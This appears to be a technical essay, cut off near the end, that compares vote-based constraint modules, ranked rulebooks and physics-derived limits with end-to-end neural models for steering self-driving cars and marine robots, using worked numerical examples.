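# Separate constraint modules with a central decision module, compared with end-to-end models

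## Modules that constrain a decision, and models trained end to end

A self-driving car has to turn sensor measurements into one action at a time while avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic law and getting to its destination. Engineers can build a separate constraint module for each requirement. Each module sends a constraint signal that marks actions as forbidden, discouraged or preferred, and a central decision module chooses among them. Alternatively, engineers can train a single end-to-end model to go from sensor input to action, without writing down each requirement. Both ideas go back to the robotics of the 1980s. Most of the evidence about them now comes from self-driving cars, but the same choice comes up for robots, marine vehicles and language models.

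### Commands and ratings

Suppose a car is coming up behind a stalled truck, with room to pass on either side. A module that measures clearance commands 20 degrees to the left, where the gap is wider. A module that follows the route commands 20 degrees to the right, because the exit is on that side. The car can take only one steering angle. The simplest way to combine the commands is to average them, but the average is zero, so the car drives straight into the truck.

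*Behavior Fusion*, a chapter on controlling a mobile robot and a camera, describes the same failure. The robot's controller averages the steering values that its rules recommend, weighting each value by the strength of its rule. When an object is directly ahead, the robot could safely steer left or right, but the average is zero, so it goes straight. It either hits the object or, if it manages to stop, stays stuck in front of it.

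Averaging works for many simpler controllers. A weighted average always lies between the values that go into it, so if the acceptable settings form one unbroken range, an average of acceptable settings is also acceptable. An obstacle splits that range in two, and the average can then fall among the unacceptable settings in between.

Benjamin (2026), in *Introduction to Marine Autonomy*, a lecture for an MIT course on unmanned vessels, illustrates this with a choice of films. If you want to see film number 2 and your friend wants number 6, you wouldn't average the numbers and see number 4. Benjamin also notes that a module that finds two equally good directions still sends only one of them, which makes an intelligent compromise with the other modules less likely. In the truck example, the clearance module may have found the right-hand gap adequate too, but the command "left" doesn't include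 that information.

Each module can instead rate every option. For example, the clearance module might give left +0.9, straight −1 and right +0.6, while the route module gives left −0.5, straight +0.2 and right +0.8. The totals are +0.4, −0.8 and +1.4, so the car passes on the right. This method adds ratings of the same steering angle rather than averaging different angles, so the chosen option is always one that both modules have rated. In *DAMN*, an early vote-based system for steering mobile robots, Rosenblatt (1997) describes this as selecting an action "without the need to average commands".

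### The parts of the architecture

The design has three ingredients. There is a set A of candidate actions, such as steering angles or short paths. There are n constraint modules, where module i is a function sᵢ(x, a) that takes the current sensor information x and a candidate a and returns a signal. And there is a selection rule F, which takes all the signals for all the candidates and returns one member of A:

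a* = F(s₁(x, ·), …, sₙ(x, ·))

The dot stands for "every candidate in A". The signal can be a vote, a cost, a yes or no, or the name of a violated rule. If the signals are numerical votes, F might add them up, perhaps after weighting them, and take the candidate with the highest total. If they are permissions, F might discard every candidate that any module forbids and choose among the rest. The designer then also has to supply a fallback, such as a controlled stop, in case no candidates remain.

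Kaminka, in *Command and Behavior Fusion*, a set of university lecture notes, works through a small case. A robot's obstacle-avoidance module can accept any heading from 20 to 160 degrees, with 90 the best. Its goal-seeking module can accept −30 to 30, with 0 the best. Each module rates four headings (the ratings are only illustrative, and do not line up exactly with the ranges):

| Heading | Avoid obstacle | Seek goal | Plain sum | Sum with "avoid" doubled and "seek" halved |
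|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20° | −20 | +25 | +5 | −27.5 |
| 20° | −10 | +5 | −5 | −17.5 |
| 30° | +30 | +10 | +40 | +65 |
| 160° | +60 | −30 | +30 | +105 |

The plain sum selects 30 degrees, which lies inside both ranges. The last column applies Kaminka's adjustment for a nearby obstacle and selects 160 degrees, almost directly away from the goal. The modules sent the same signals both times, so the difference comes entirely from F. The goal module's −30 was a soft signal. It counted against the sharp turn, but a larger number in favor of the turn outweighed it. A hard limit from the goal module would have ruled out 160 degrees whatever the total.

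Each candidate also has to be a complete action. Kaminka warns that if the system chooses speed and heading separately, it can combine one module's speed with another module's heading, a combination neither module rated. Having modules rate whole combinations avoids this, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty steering angles and twenty speeds make 400 candidates, and a third variable with twenty settings makes 8,000. Benjamin gives this growth as the main problem with having every module vote on every option.

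The definition allows any kind of computation inside a module, such as a hand-written formula for the speed at which a vehicle tips over or a neural network with millions of weights, as long as the module does not send an action directly to the wheels.

### Pipelines and overriding layers

In writing about self-driving cars, "modular" usually refers to a sequence of stages rather than a set of modules that constrain a central decision. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the standard five: sensing, perception, prediction and decision-making, planning, and control. Perception turns camera and laser data into a list of objects, prediction estimates where those objects will go, planning draws a path around them, and control turns the wheel. Each stage has to rely on the output of the one before it. A detector typically passes on a box and a label for each object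 and drops the rest of the scene, and if it misreads a traffic light, the planner will base its path on that error.

Constraint modules work in parallel: each assesses the same candidates, and no module's output replaces another's. That alone does not protect the car against a misread traffic light, since several modules may well rely on the same detector. The planning stage of an ordinary pipeline can also contain a set of constraint modules and a selector. So a finding that pipelines pass errors downstream is stronger evidence about how the modules get their information than about whether rating candidates is a good way to decide.

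The subsumption architecture, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced in 1986, is an older, related design. Brooks built robot controllers out of layers, each with its own task and its own path from sensors to motors. In the usual example, the tasks are avoiding objects, wandering, exploring and building maps. The layers run in parallel, as constraint modules do, but each one issues commands, and a fixed order of priority settles conflicts. Only a higher layer can block a lower layer's output and substitute its own.

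In Kaminka's example, a robot heads for either 90 degrees or 0, depending on which of its two layers has priority. Either heading is outside the other layer's acceptable range, although anything between 20 and 30 degrees would have satisfied both. Averaging the two headings gives 45 degrees, which is still outside the goal-seeking range.

A goal-seeking layer that overrides an obstacle-avoidance layer must still avoid obstacles, so it may need its own copy of that layer's reasoning. The two layers would then be separate mostly in name.

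Brooks's scheme reacts fast and works well when a robot has only a few goals. Benjamin rejects its method of selecting actions and its reliance on emergent behaviour, arguing that marine robots have to be predictable, but calls building up competence layer by layer "extremely powerful in practice".

### Why one component decides

Modules could also resolve conflicts by suppressing one another directly, without a central selector. The usual argument against this comes from neuroscience. In *The basal ganglia*, Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) propose that a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain evolved as a central switch between competing behaviours. They base their case partly on a count of connections, which they credit to earlier work by McFarland and by Snaith and Holland.

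If n behaviours inhibit one another directly, each needs a link to every other, which makes n(n − 1) links. With a central selector, each behaviour needs one link in and one link back, or 2n altogether. For 20 behaviours that is 380 links against 40. Adding a twenty-first costs 40 new links in the direct network and 2 in the centralised one. (The counts are equal at n = 3, so a very small system saves nothing.)

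Links in a brain use energy and take up space. In software they use almost no resources to run, but someone has to decide how strongly each module should suppress each of the others, and check those decisions again whenever a module is added. I think the argument therefore still applies to software, though in a weaker form.

 

A central selector can only compare signals that share a scale, which Redgrave and colleagues call a "common currency". Someone still has to decide how much lateness to accept for a given amount of extra clearance, and a central selector makes that decision visible but no easier. Their selector also does a simpler job than the one defined above, because it compares how urgent each behaviour is and gives control to the winner, so each link carries a single number. A constraint module rates every candidate, so 20 modules and 400 candidates produce 8,000 ratings per decision.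 The link count therefore supports having a central selector, but leaves open whether it should compromise between modules or pick a winner.

Redgrave and colleagues' second argument applies more readily to software. If a dedicated component selects the behaviour, engineers can improve a module without changing the selector, or improve the selector without changing the modules. But a change made for some other purpose can alter which behaviour is selected when selection emerges from the interactions of the whole network.

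They also describe dithering, a fault that any selector has to guard against, in which two closely matched options alternate as the winner. In front of the stalled truck, a selector that switched between left and right several times a second would steer roughly straight ahead, and the averaging problem would return. The remedy is persistence, which means giving the current choice a small bonus so that the system switches only when another option is clearly better.

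### End-to-end training

An end-to-end model is a single function, a = f(x; θ), from sensor input x to action a, with no selector of this kind to design. Here θ stands for all the model's adjustable numbers, or weights. In the simplest form of training, engineers record what a human driver did in many situations, measure how far the model's action differs from the driver's, and adjust θ to reduce the difference.

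What makes this end to end is how far the adjustment reaches. Split the model into an early part that computes z = g(x) and a late part that computes a = h(z), and let L be the error in the final action. The chain rule of calculus gives the effect of the early weights on the error as a product:

∂L/∂θ_g = (∂L/∂a) · (∂h/∂z) · (∂g/∂θ_g)

The steering error passes back through the late part and changes the early part too. The expression has no term for lanes or pedestrians, so the intermediate result z becomes whatever helps reduce the steering error, and it may not correspond to anything an engineer could name.

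The first driving example is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), from 1989. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a three-layer network at Carnegie Mellon University that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and output the direction to travel. The network was tiny by today's standards. Kapse lists 30 × 32 input units for the camera, 8 × 32 for the range finder and one for feedback about the brightness of the road, followed by 29 hidden units and 46 output units. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has about 36,600 weights.

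Pomerleau trained the network on simulated road images, and it then followed real roads on the university's test vehicle "under certain field conditions". In a later paper from the project, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the network instead learned from a human driver's live responses, and it learned to steer a modified Chevy van in under five minutes. It did this on several kinds of road, including unpaved single-lane roads and multilane roads with painted lines. Much of the appeal of the approach is that nobody had to write a lane detector for any of them.

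A network trained end to end can be one module in a modular system. The units in ALVINN's output layer covered the range from sharp left to sharp right, so their activity gave a graded rating of many steering directions, much like the output of a constraint module. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon later used these ratings by connecting ALVINN to a vote-based arbiter. ALVINN handled road following, while separate modules handled obstacle avoidance and tip-over prevention.

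### Two questions under one label

"Modular" and "end-to-end" sound like opposites, but they answer different questions. One is whether the parts of a system exchange information in a form that people can read, such as a list of objects or a cost for each path. The other is whether engineers train the parts together, so that an error in the final action adjusts all of them. The answers can vary independently, which gives four kinds of system:

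| | Separate training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Readable interfaces | The ordinary driving pipeline; constraint modules that engineers build one at a time | A network whose stages output objects, forecasts and path costs, with the error in the final path adjusting every stage |
| No readable interfaces | A vision network from another task, whose unlabelled features feed a steering network that engineers train afterwards | ALVINN |

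By the definition given above, every system in the right-hand column is trained end to end, including those with readable stages. Kapse uses "hybrid" for designs that combine the strengths of modular and end-to-end systems, but the label doesn't specify whether a design is mixed in its training or in its interfaces. An ordinary pipeline and a network like ALVINN differ in both, so if one drives better in a test, the result cannot show whether joint training or the missing interfaces made the difference.

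A system designed for the top right cell may not stay there during training. If the only training error comes from the final action, a stage that starts out producing a map of nearby cars can end up producing some other code that leads to better steering. Engineers can keep it producing a map by adding a penalty for map errors, so that the total error becomes L_action + λ·L_map, where λ sets the weight of map errors relative to driving errors.

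Constraint modules belong in the top row, because a rating attached to a named action is a readable interface. They can be in either column. Joint training is harder when the selector picks the candidate with the highest total, because almost any small change in the ratings leaves its choice the same. The error then provides no useful gradient for training the modules. A common solution is to train with a softened rule that gives each candidate a probability that rises with its total, then choose the single best candidate when the vehicle drives.

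## Combining votes and costs

The usual way to combine soft signals is a weighted sum. The designer gives each module a weight, and the decision module picks the candidate with the best total. Modules can send either votes or costs, since a cost is a vote with its sign reversed.

Rosenblatt's DAMN used this method to steer land robots in the 1990s, and the IvP Helm uses it on boats and underwater vehicles today.

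### Votes on steering commands

DAMN stands for Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation. Its candidate actions are steering arcs that run from hard left to hard right. Each module i gives every arc a vote vᵢ(a) between −1 and +1, and a central "arbiter" works out the total

T(a) = w₁v₁(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

with weights that add up to 1. The arbiter smooths the totals across adjacent arcs, fits a parabola to the highest total and the ones on either side, and steers along the parabola's peak. This lets the vehicle take an arc that falls between two on the list. In one example, one module most prefers a curvature of 0.040 and another prefers to go straight, and the arbiter ends up commanding 0.033. That looks a lot like averaging, but an obstacle module could still vote down the arcs in between and push the peak elsewhere.

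Modules arrive at their votes in different ways. The obstacle-avoidance module votes for arcs that are clear and against arcs that lead to an obstacle, more strongly the closer the obstacle is. It also votes mildly against near misses. The goal-seeking module starts from a single desired turn and spreads its votes around it in a bell curve. The tip-over module uses physics. On level ground, the sharpest curve a vehicle can take at speed v without rolling over is

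κ_max = ηg / v²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and η is the sideways distance from the vehicle's center of gravity to its wheels, divided by the height of the center of gravity. If η is 1, the tightest safe turn at 10 meters per second has a radius of about 10 meters, and at 20 meters per second it is about 41 meters. The module votes against anything tighter. A vehicle either rolls over or it doesn't, but the arbiter treats this vote like any other number, so enough votes from other modules could in principle outweigh it.

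The modules also run at different speeds. One might vote ten times a second and a route planner only once every ten seconds, and the arbiter uses the latest votes from each. Rosenblatt wanted this because sensors and the programs that process their data work at different rates. The drawback is that votes become outdated. At 5 meters per second, a vehicle travels 50 meters between two votes from that route planner, and a "soft left" from its new position leads to a different place.

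### Rating places instead of actions

A later version of DAMN deals with this by having modules rate possible states of the world, such as the vehicle being at a particular spot. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation* describes how the arbiter keeps these ratings, or utilities, in a local map, so a bad rating for a ditch stays attached to the ditch while the vehicle moves. The arbiter evaluates each steering command by predicting where it would take the vehicle on the map, and can allow for the vehicle's slow response to the wheel.

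Modules can also report how uncertain they are. The arbiter then picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · U(s)

P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and U(s) is the combined utility of that state. Suppose one path has a 2% chance of ending in a ditch, with a utility of −100, and another has a 50% chance of brushing a bush, with a utility of −4. Both have an expected utility of −2. In the voting version, the module would have had to combine likelihood and severity into one number before sending it. Here the arbiter receives them separately, so an engineer who thinks the ditch should be −1,000 can change that without changing the probabilities. However, the arbiter is more complicated, and its model of the vehicle has to be right for any module's ratings to count toward the right action.

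### Searching millions of actions

DAMN mostly chose a steering arc and then a speed. The IvP Helm, which Michael Benjamin developed for marine vehicles, chooses heading, speed and sometimes depth together. *Multi-Objective Optimization in the IvP Helm* (Benjamin, 2026) gives a typical setup with 360 headings, 21 speeds and 491 depths, or 3,711,960 possible actions. The helm in this example runs four times a second, which doesn't leave enough time to check every action.

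The helm's modules, which Benjamin calls behaviours, therefore divide the space of actions into boxes, or "pieces", instead of listing a rating for every action. Each piece covers a range of each variable, such as headings from 40 to 60 degrees and speeds from 1 to 2 meters per second, and has a linear formula for the ratings inside it. IvP stands for interval programming, after these ranges.

When two pieces from different behaviours overlap, the solver can add their formulas. Benjamin (2004), in *The Interval Programming Model for Multi-Objective Decision Making*, gives this example with two variables:

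| | Range of x | Range of y | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece from one behaviour | 4 to 10 | 5 to 40 | 3x − 8y + 18 |
| Piece from another behaviour | 8 to 20 | 1 to 25 | 5x + 6y − 11 |
| Overlap | 8 to 10 | 5 to 25 | 8x − 2y + 7 |

In the overlap, the rating goes up with x and down with y, so the best point is the corner where x = 10 and y = 5, with a rating of 77. The solver finds this corner from the signs of the two slopes, without evaluating the other points in the box.

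To find the best action overall, the solver intersects a piece from the first behaviour with a piece from the second, and continues until it has included one piece from every behaviour. With three behaviours and 500 pieces each, there are 125 million combinations, far more than the number of actions. But most pieces don't overlap, and once an intersection is empty, the solver can drop every combination that contains it. Benjamin says this gives "an enormous amount of pruning" for very little computation. The solver can also drop a branch if even an optimistic estimate of its rating is below the best rating found so far. Neither shortcut can discard the best answer, so the solver is guaranteed to find the highest weighted sum.

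That guarantee applies to the pieces, which only approximate the ratings a behaviour would give if it had time to consider every action. If the approximate total is never off by more than E, the chosen action can be worse than the true best by at most 2E: the solver might overrate its choice by E and underrate the best action by E. Ratings for collision avoidance tend to have steep edges, since a small change of course can turn a near miss into a hit. They also depend on heading and speed together, because two boats only collide if they reach the same place at the same time. Benjamin's tools can split the worst-fitting pieces into smaller ones, at the cost of some computing time. (A behaviour can also leave an action out of all its pieces, which works as a veto.)

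*Intro to the IvP Helm and Behaviors* (Benjamin, 2026) explains that in each cycle the helm reads new messages, works out which behaviours should be running, collects their functions, solves for the best action and publishes it. The priority weights are settings in a mission file. In one beginner's mission, the behaviours for surveying an area and returning home both have a weight of 100, but the weights don't matter because only one of the two is ever active at a time. They would matter if, for instance, a collision-avoidance behaviour were active during the survey.

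A person choosing between jobs can compare several trade-offs between salary and distance before picking one. As Benjamin points out in the lecture on optimization, a robot that makes several decisions a second can't ask a person to pick a trade-off each time, so it needs its weights in advance.

### What people use it for in 2026

MIT reports that MOOS-IvP, the software around the helm, has run on dozens of types of vehicle since its release in 2006. Nordbye's *Coastal Monitoring* describes a recent one, a survey vessel called RAN that 20 students from five universities built in Horten, Norway. Its software includes a behaviour for avoiding other boats under COLREGs, the international right-of-way rules at sea. In *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming*, Paine, Bizyaeva and Benjamin (2025) used interval programming on fleets of small uncrewed boats that took water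 samples, guarded a valuable vessel and played capture the flag. The boats influenced one another's choice of team, but each solved for its own heading and speed.

Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, put a neural network into the weighted sum. Their boats had to reach as many simulated swimmers as possible in an area of 100 by 60 meters. Each boat had a small network trained by evolution to find swimmers. A program repeatedly kept the networks whose teams rescued the most, copied them and changed the copies at random. The boat combined the network's output with two hand-written behaviours, one for COLREGs and one for staying inside the area. The researchers could train the networks without these two behaviours, add them later and adjust the balance by changing the weights, without retraining.

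But the weight on rescue could also be so high that the best-rated action led to a collision, and river currents could push boats together. The team therefore added a filter on the real boats that overrides the helm to keep vehicles 13 meters apart. In the team's reported tests, up to eight real boats avoided collisions, but because the filter was running, those tests can't show that the weighted sum would have been safe by itself.

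A subtler limitation is that the network outputs only one speed and one heading. To add these to the sum, the system converts them into ratings for every action, with the peak at those values. DAMN's goal-seeking module does much the same with its bell curve. Like a plain command, such ratings contain no real information about the alternatives.

### How the weights decide

Suppose a car comes up behind an obstacle and can brake, pass on the left or pass on the right. Three modules vote:

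| | Brake | Pass left | Pass right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Comfort | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Obstacle avoidance | 0.8 | −1.0 | 0 |
| **Total, equal weights** | 0.0 | **0.3** | 0.2 |
| **Total, obstacle weight 1.2** | 0.16 | 0.1 | **0.2** |
| **Total, obstacle weight 2** | **0.8** | −0.7 | 0.2 |

With equal weights the car passes on the left, even though the obstacle module has objected as strongly as the scale allows. Progress and comfort together simply add up to more. Changing the obstacle weight to 1.2 makes the car pass on the right, and at 2 it brakes. (These weights don't add up to 1 as DAMN's do, but dividing them all by the same number wouldn't change the winner.)

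If w is the obstacle weight and the other weights stay at 1, the totals are 0.8w − 0.8 for braking, 1.3 − w for passing left and 0.2 for passing right. So the car passes left when w is below 1.1, passes right between 1.1 and 1.25, and brakes above 1.25. Increasing w by less than 14% can change the decision from passing left to braking, even if the road and the modules' assessment of it stay the same.

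Kaminka's robot turned almost directly away from its goal when obstacle avoidance got more weight. If goal-seeking gets the extra weight instead, the robot heads for −20 degrees, the heading the avoidance module rated worst.

DAMN's vehicles reached their goals and avoided obstacles with weights of 0.75 for obstacle avoidance and 0.25 for goal-seeking, and also with 0.9 and 0.1, which are ratios of 3 to 1 and 9 to 1. These results don't rule out sensitivity at other weights. In the car example, obstacle weights of 3 and 9 also give the same result, because any weight above 1.25 means braking. A system can be insensitive to its weights over a wide range and still be very sensitive near a threshold, and the thresholds change with every new set of votes.

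A very large obstacle weight would make the car brake whenever braking got a slightly better obstacle vote than passing, even for a plastic bag at the side of the road. This is because the same weight applies to both serious and trivial warnings.

Engineers can also make the weights depend on the situation. Kaminka suggests rules such as increasing the weight of avoidance when an obstacle is close, and DAMN has an optional "mode manager" that can adjust weights during a mission. This helps, but safety then depends on whether the rule correctly recognizes the situation.

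A weighted sum can't select some sensible compromises, even with good weights. Suppose passing on the right gets 0 for progress instead of 0.3, so that its votes are 0, −0.1 and 0. No module votes strongly against it. Let p, c and o be the weights for progress, comfort and obstacle avoidance. Passing on the right beats passing on the left only if o > 0.9p + 0.5c, and beats braking only if o < 0.75p + 0.125c. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, so the car will always pass on the left or brake. Yet passing on the right is Pareto optimal, because each alternative is worse for at least one module. Maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights always selects a Pareto-optimal action, but it can't select every Pareto-optimal action.

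### Units and double counting

A weighted sum also goes wrong if the modules use different scales. If the comfort module voted on a scale from −10 to 10, its votes would be −2, 4 and −1. An obstacle weight of 2 made the car brake before, but with these votes passing left would get 2.9 and braking −1.0.

Giving every module the same scale fixes that mistake but not the underlying problem. One of DAMN's route planners converts the remaining cost d of reaching the goal into a vote like this:

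v(a) = (d_max − d) / (d_max − d_min)

The best arc always gets 1 and the worst always gets 0, so the planner votes just as strongly for the shorter of two routes when they are 1,000 and 1,002 meters long as when they are 1,000 and 3,000. A scale that stops at −1 may not distinguish scraping a mirror from hitting a pedestrian. The scale contains the designer's trade-off between delay and injury, but the final votes don't show it.

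Adding modules can also upset the balance. Rosenblatt designed DAMN so that engineers could develop modules independently and add abilities step by step. But suppose someone adds an arrival-time module that votes exactly as the car's progress module does, so that progress in effect counts twice. With an obstacle weight of 2, braking drops from 0.8 to 0.2, passing left rises to 0.2, and passing right rises to 0.5. The car now passes on the right instead of braking, although nobody has changed the obstacle module or its weight. Any modules that measure overlapping things can have this effect, and many mild preferences can together outweigh one serious warning.

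A compromise between votes is sometimes the wrong choice. In another of Kaminka's examples, a distant goal calls for high speed and a nearby obstacle calls for a stop. A blend of the two may leave the robot moving too fast to avoid the obstacle. DAMN's later speed arbiter avoids this problem by having each module report its maximum acceptable speed, then taking the lowest instead of adding votes. The vehicle therefore stops if any module reports zero.

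### Learned costs

Instead of writing the ratings by hand, engineers can have a neural network learn them. Zeng and colleagues did this for self-driving cars in 2019, in *End-to-End Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*. Their network takes laser scans and a map and produces a cost for each position around the car at each of several future moments. The planner generates many possible paths, adds up the costs along each one and takes the cheapest:

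C(path) = Σₜ c(xₜ, yₜ, t)

The training examples come from human drivers. For each one, the network should give the human's path a lower cost than the alternatives, with a larger margin for paths that are farther from the human's or break traffic rules. If the cost of an alternative doesn't exceed the human's by that margin, training adjusts the costs. The same network also learns to detect objects and predict their movements, and engineers can check these detections and predictions.

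*Hydra-MDP++* (2025) is closer to a set of constraint modules. Separate outputs of one network predict how each path in a fixed set of candidates would score on criteria such as collisions, traffic lights and comfort. During training, a rule-based evaluator with access to the true positions of other road users supplies the correct scores. When the car drives, the network estimates the scores from sensor data, and the planner combines them into a total for each path.

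With learning, engineers don't have to set every cost by hand, and the model can pick up on things that nobody would think to write down. But when the planner adds up learned costs, low costs along most of a path can still offset a high cost at one position. Suppose one path crosses nine positions that cost 0.1 each and a dangerous one that costs 3, for a total of 3.9. Another path crosses ten positions that cost 0.4 each, for a total of 4.0. The planner takes the first path, through the dangerous position. A single learned cost map also has no obstacle weight that an engineer can increase. How much danger counts against progress depends on the training examples and the margins, and changing it generally means retraining the network.

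## Hard limits, ranked rules and minimal corrections

In the voting example, the car passed the obstacle on the left because the votes for progress and comfort outweighed the obstacle module's vote. Giving that module a larger weight prevents this but also magnifies its trivial warnings. If a constraint must never be outvoted, engineers have to take it out of the sum. They can delete forbidden actions before the vote, rank the rules so that a lower one only breaks ties among the higher ones, or let a planner propose any action and then correct it.

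### Deleting actions before the vote

A constraint module with a hard limit sends a set Aᵢ(x), which contains the actions it allows given the current sensor information x. The central decision module keeps only the actions that appear in every set, and picks the one with the highest weighted total T(a):

a* = argmax T(a) over all a in A₁(x) ∩ A₂(x) ∩ … ∩ Aₙ(x)

The feasible set contains only the maneuvers that every module allows. Suppose the obstacle module now vetoes passing on the left and votes on the other two maneuvers as before. With equal weights, braking gets 0.0 and passing on the right gets 0.2, so the car passes on the right. The progress and comfort votes for passing on the left still add up to 1.3, but the veto rules out that maneuver regardless of its total.

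The weights still affect the choice among the remaining actions. Above an obstacle weight of 1.25, the car still brakes instead of passing on the right. The veto also lets the car choose the compromise that no positive weights could select, in which passing on the right got votes of 0, −0.1 and 0. With passing on the left ruled out, passing on the right only has to outscore braking. With an obstacle weight of 0.8 it does, scoring −0.10 against −0.16 for braking.

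If two modules veto the same action, the effect is the same as if one had, so the double counting that upset the weighted sum can't happen here. On the other hand, each new module can only remove actions, never restore one. A veto also has no degrees. If a module requires 1 meter of clearance, a path with 0.99 meters is out, and a path with 1.01 meters is as good as one with 5 unless a soft signal also rewards clearance. (Whether 1 meter is the right number is a separate problem.)

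*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of ways to build traffic law into automated driving, describes a planner that looks up the traffic rules that apply to the current scene and removes the maneuvers that would break them. For example, when the planner detects a no-passing zone, it disables lane changes for overtaking. If it fails to detect the zone, overtaking stays in the set of feasible maneuvers.

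### A following distance from physics

Some limits follow from how fast vehicles can stop. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, derives a set of these limits in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a collision. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a highway can't stop other cars from hitting it.

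The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. The rear car needs enough room to stop even if the front car suddenly brakes hard:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The last column gives values for an example:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r, v_f | Speeds of the rear and front cars | 20 m/s each |
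| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Most the rear car might accelerate during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b_r | Least the rear car will brake after that | 4 m/s² |
| b_f | Most the front car will brake | 8 m/s² |

During the response time, the rear car covers 10.25 meters and accelerates to 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8, or about 55.1 meters, to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16, or 25 meters. The rear car must therefore start at least 40.4 meters behind.

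If b_f is 6 m/s² instead of 8, the front car takes 33.3 meters to stop and the minimum distance falls to 32.0 meters. This shorter distance is safe only if the front car brakes no harder than 6 m/s². If it brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car has 57 meters to stop and may need 65.4, so it can hit the front car even if it follows the rule.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a larger b_f covers more cases but makes the car drive more defensively. With an infinite b_f, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. In the example, that means keeping 65.4 meters back, and traffic couldn't flow normally. They argue that regulators should set these numbers, since they determine what a driver may assume about other people.

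When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake at b_r or more after its response time, and keep braking until the gap is safe again. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction. The car starts at a safe gap, and each time the gap becomes too small, the response either restores a safe gap or stops the car without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalized the car-following rule in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, and proved that collisions can't happen under it. The proof also applies to Python code generated from the model.

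RSS calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby car. If the limits are +1, −4 and +2 m/s², the car brakes at 4 m/s² and satisfies all three. This works because each limit is a maximum, so some acceleration always satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it might have to both accelerate for the vehicle behind and brake for the one in front.

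Roads that cross or merge can produce the same kind of conflict. In one of their examples, a car should continue straight along one route because of a yellow car, and keep to the center of another route because of a red one. It can't do both, so they had to add definitions for junctions, based on right of way.

### Ranking the rules

A self-driving car must sometimes choose among actions that all break a rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy handled this with a rulebook, which is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. A rule about a 45 km/h speed limit might count the seconds the car spends above it, and a rule about harm might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

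If the order is complete, the planner compares outcomes the way a dictionary orders words. It looks at the top rule first and moves down to the next only when there is a tie. In one of the paper's examples, a car has four possible paths around an obstacle:

| Path | Blocked | Crosses lane boundary | Too close to obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
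| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Not being blocked has the highest priority, which puts path a last. If staying in the lane comes next, the car takes path b and squeezes past the obstacle. If clearance comes next, paths c and d tie, and the car takes c because it is shorter. Path b's poor clearance then counts against it no matter how much shorter it is.

Designers can also leave some rules unranked relative to each other. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some higher-ranked rule. If neither lane keeping nor clearance outranks the other, paths b and c aren't comparable, and whoever builds the planner decides how to choose between them. Rules can also share a rank. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a weighted sum corresponds to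 putting all the rules at one rank, so a single rulebook can trade comfort against efficiency while ranking both below safety.

Suppose a car is going too fast to stop for an obstacle, and the only way around it is across a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. Censi and colleagues then put an oncoming vehicle in the other lane and split the collision rule in two, ranking the rule against collisions that would be the car's fault above the rule against other collisions. Now the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. Under this ranking, a minor collision that is the car's fault is treated as worse than a severe one that isn't. Many people would object to this, but they can see the ranking and argue for a different one.

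Ranking the rules solves the problem with the extra arrival-time module, which changed the car's decision by counting progress twice. Censi and colleagues prove that a new rule at the bottom of the order never reverses an existing strict preference, so it can only settle cases that the other rules left undecided.

Precise scores hardly ever tie. If the top rule measured clearance exactly, the rules below it would almost never matter, and the car would prefer 1.50 meters of clearance to 1.49 even if this made the trip ten minutes longer. A threshold fixes this by giving every path with enough clearance the same score, which is 0 in the table above. But a predicted probability of collision is rarely exactly zero, so a rule about risk needs its own threshold or some other way to treat nearly equal risks as equal. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) addresses the related problem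 of controlling a vehicle by a rulebook when outcomes are uncertain.

The right order can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark built on rulebooks, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may rank above some road rules so that it can briefly drive against traffic. *ScenicRules* also presents an algorithm that swaps the priorities of groups of rules to match people's judgments of which of two paths is better. If the order changes with the situation, the system has to recognize the situation correctly, just as it does when weights change.

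### Changing the proposed action as little as possible

The methods so far choose from a list of candidates. A control barrier function instead takes one proposed command, which can come from any planner, and changes it only as much as safety requires. Engineers first write a function h(x) that is zero or positive whenever the system is in a safe state. They then solve a small optimization problem many times a second:

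minimize ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −k·h(x)

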